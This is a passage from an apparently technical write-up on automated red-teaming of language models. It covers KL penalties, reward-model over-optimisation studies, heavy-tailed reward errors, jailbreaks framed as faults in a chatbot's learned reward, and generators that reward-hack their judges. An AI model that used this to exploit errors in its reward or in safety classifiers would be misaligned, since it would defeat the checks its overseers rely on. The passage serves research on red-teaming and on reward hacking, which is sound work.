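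Such a small KL penalty gives little protection in theory. At the optimum, the odds of one prompt over another are scaled by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.005, a prompt that succeeds 5 percentage points more often than another has its odds multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training stops long before the optimum, but it moves in that direction.

Tava tested only one training setup, so we can't tell whether a heavier KL penalty or a fixed target would have preserved more variety. The decision to stop after twelve rounds was also based partly on interim results, which makes the reported confidence intervals too optimistic. The three runs still gave very similar results, consistent with what Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

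### How far to push a learned reward

Fluency terms and novelty rewards both address known faults in a harm score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies the effects of heavily optimising a learned reward whose faults nobody has identified. It calls the damage over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law in which the measured reward keeps improving while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse.

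Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of ratings, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. The researchers trained a separate reward model, the proxy, on the gold-standard model's labels, then optimised a language model against the proxy. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Over-optimisation can occur with either method.

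For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, the gain in the gold-standard score is

R(d) = d · (A − B · log d),

where A and B are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The gain rises, reaches a peak at d = exp(A/B − 1), and is back to zero at d = exp(A/B). The distance at which the whole gain has disappeared is therefore always e, or about 2.7, times the distance at the peak. In terms of KL divergence, which is d², it is about 7.4 times as far.

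A KL penalty with the right weight can keep training near the peak. As with early stopping, a red team can't locate the peak from the training reward, so it would need another check, such as having people periodically read a sample of the target's replies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold-standard score, the curve above fit with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the curve above, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

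That study also tried correcting for answer length, a simple feature that models learn to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and preference, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Perplexity terms may have the same problem, because they also correct one known fault. Once gibberish is no longer rewarded, the generator may exploit another error in the classifier.

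*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as the closest empirical precedent for its own work, but notes that varying the amount of preference data in that experiment revealed no clear law for its effect. These curves also come from models trained to give answers that people prefer, not from prompt generators, so a red team shouldn't expect the same constants, and the shape may differ too.

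### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward depends on how often the reward has very large errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are very rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best generator become arbitrarily good. If they are heavy-tailed, some generators earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

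When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty never outweighs the gain from exploiting them, because there is always a rarer and larger error that gives more reward for less divergence. As a rough example, suppose one text in a million from the starting model gets a reward 1,000 points too high. A generator that writes such texts 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, because 99% of its output hasn't changed. Now suppose one text in a billion gets a reward a million points too high. Writing such texts 0.01% of the time gains about 100 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.001.

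Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and their results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that this may not hold for future rewards, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

Most of the harm scores described here can't fail in this way. A classifier's probability never exceeds 1, so its error can't either. A team that used the classifier's raw score, before converting it to a probability, would lose that protection. The limit also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, because a false positive with a score of 0.80 can still outscore every real failure.

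### Errors in the target and errors in the judge

A jailbreak can also be understood as a fault in a reward, this time the target's. Developers often train a chatbot to earn a high score from a reward model while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. The formula for the optimum then applies to the chatbot's responses, and rearranging it gives

R(x, y) = β · log( probability of y after training / probability of y before training ) + a constant for each prompt.

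R(x, y) is the reward that the chatbot behaves as if it had learned. For most harmful requests, this reward is higher for a refusal than for a harmful answer. On this view, a jailbreak is a prompt for which the harmful answer has the higher reward, contrary to what the developers intended. This can happen with fluent or garbled prompts, and perplexity does not directly indicate it.

A red team that trains a generator is thus using one learned reward to look for errors in another. Optimisation will find errors in the judge as readily as errors in the target, and both raise the training reward. If the judge's errors are on readable prompts, the only remedy is a better judge or several different ones.

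Padmakumar and colleagues provide some evidence that varied judging helps. They saw no significant reward hacking in their main experiments, which they credit to the generator's detailed instructions and to the judge's rubrics, which differed for each kind of failure. In early experiments, they trained a generator for a single kind of failure and took the reward directly from one rule-based detector. The prompts in those experiments were simpler, and they saw more reward hacking.

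The two setups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the judge. For the kinds of failure covered in training, a larger model from the same family also judged the final results with the same rubrics. If a rubric rewarded the wrong thing, the training reward and the final score could both be too high.
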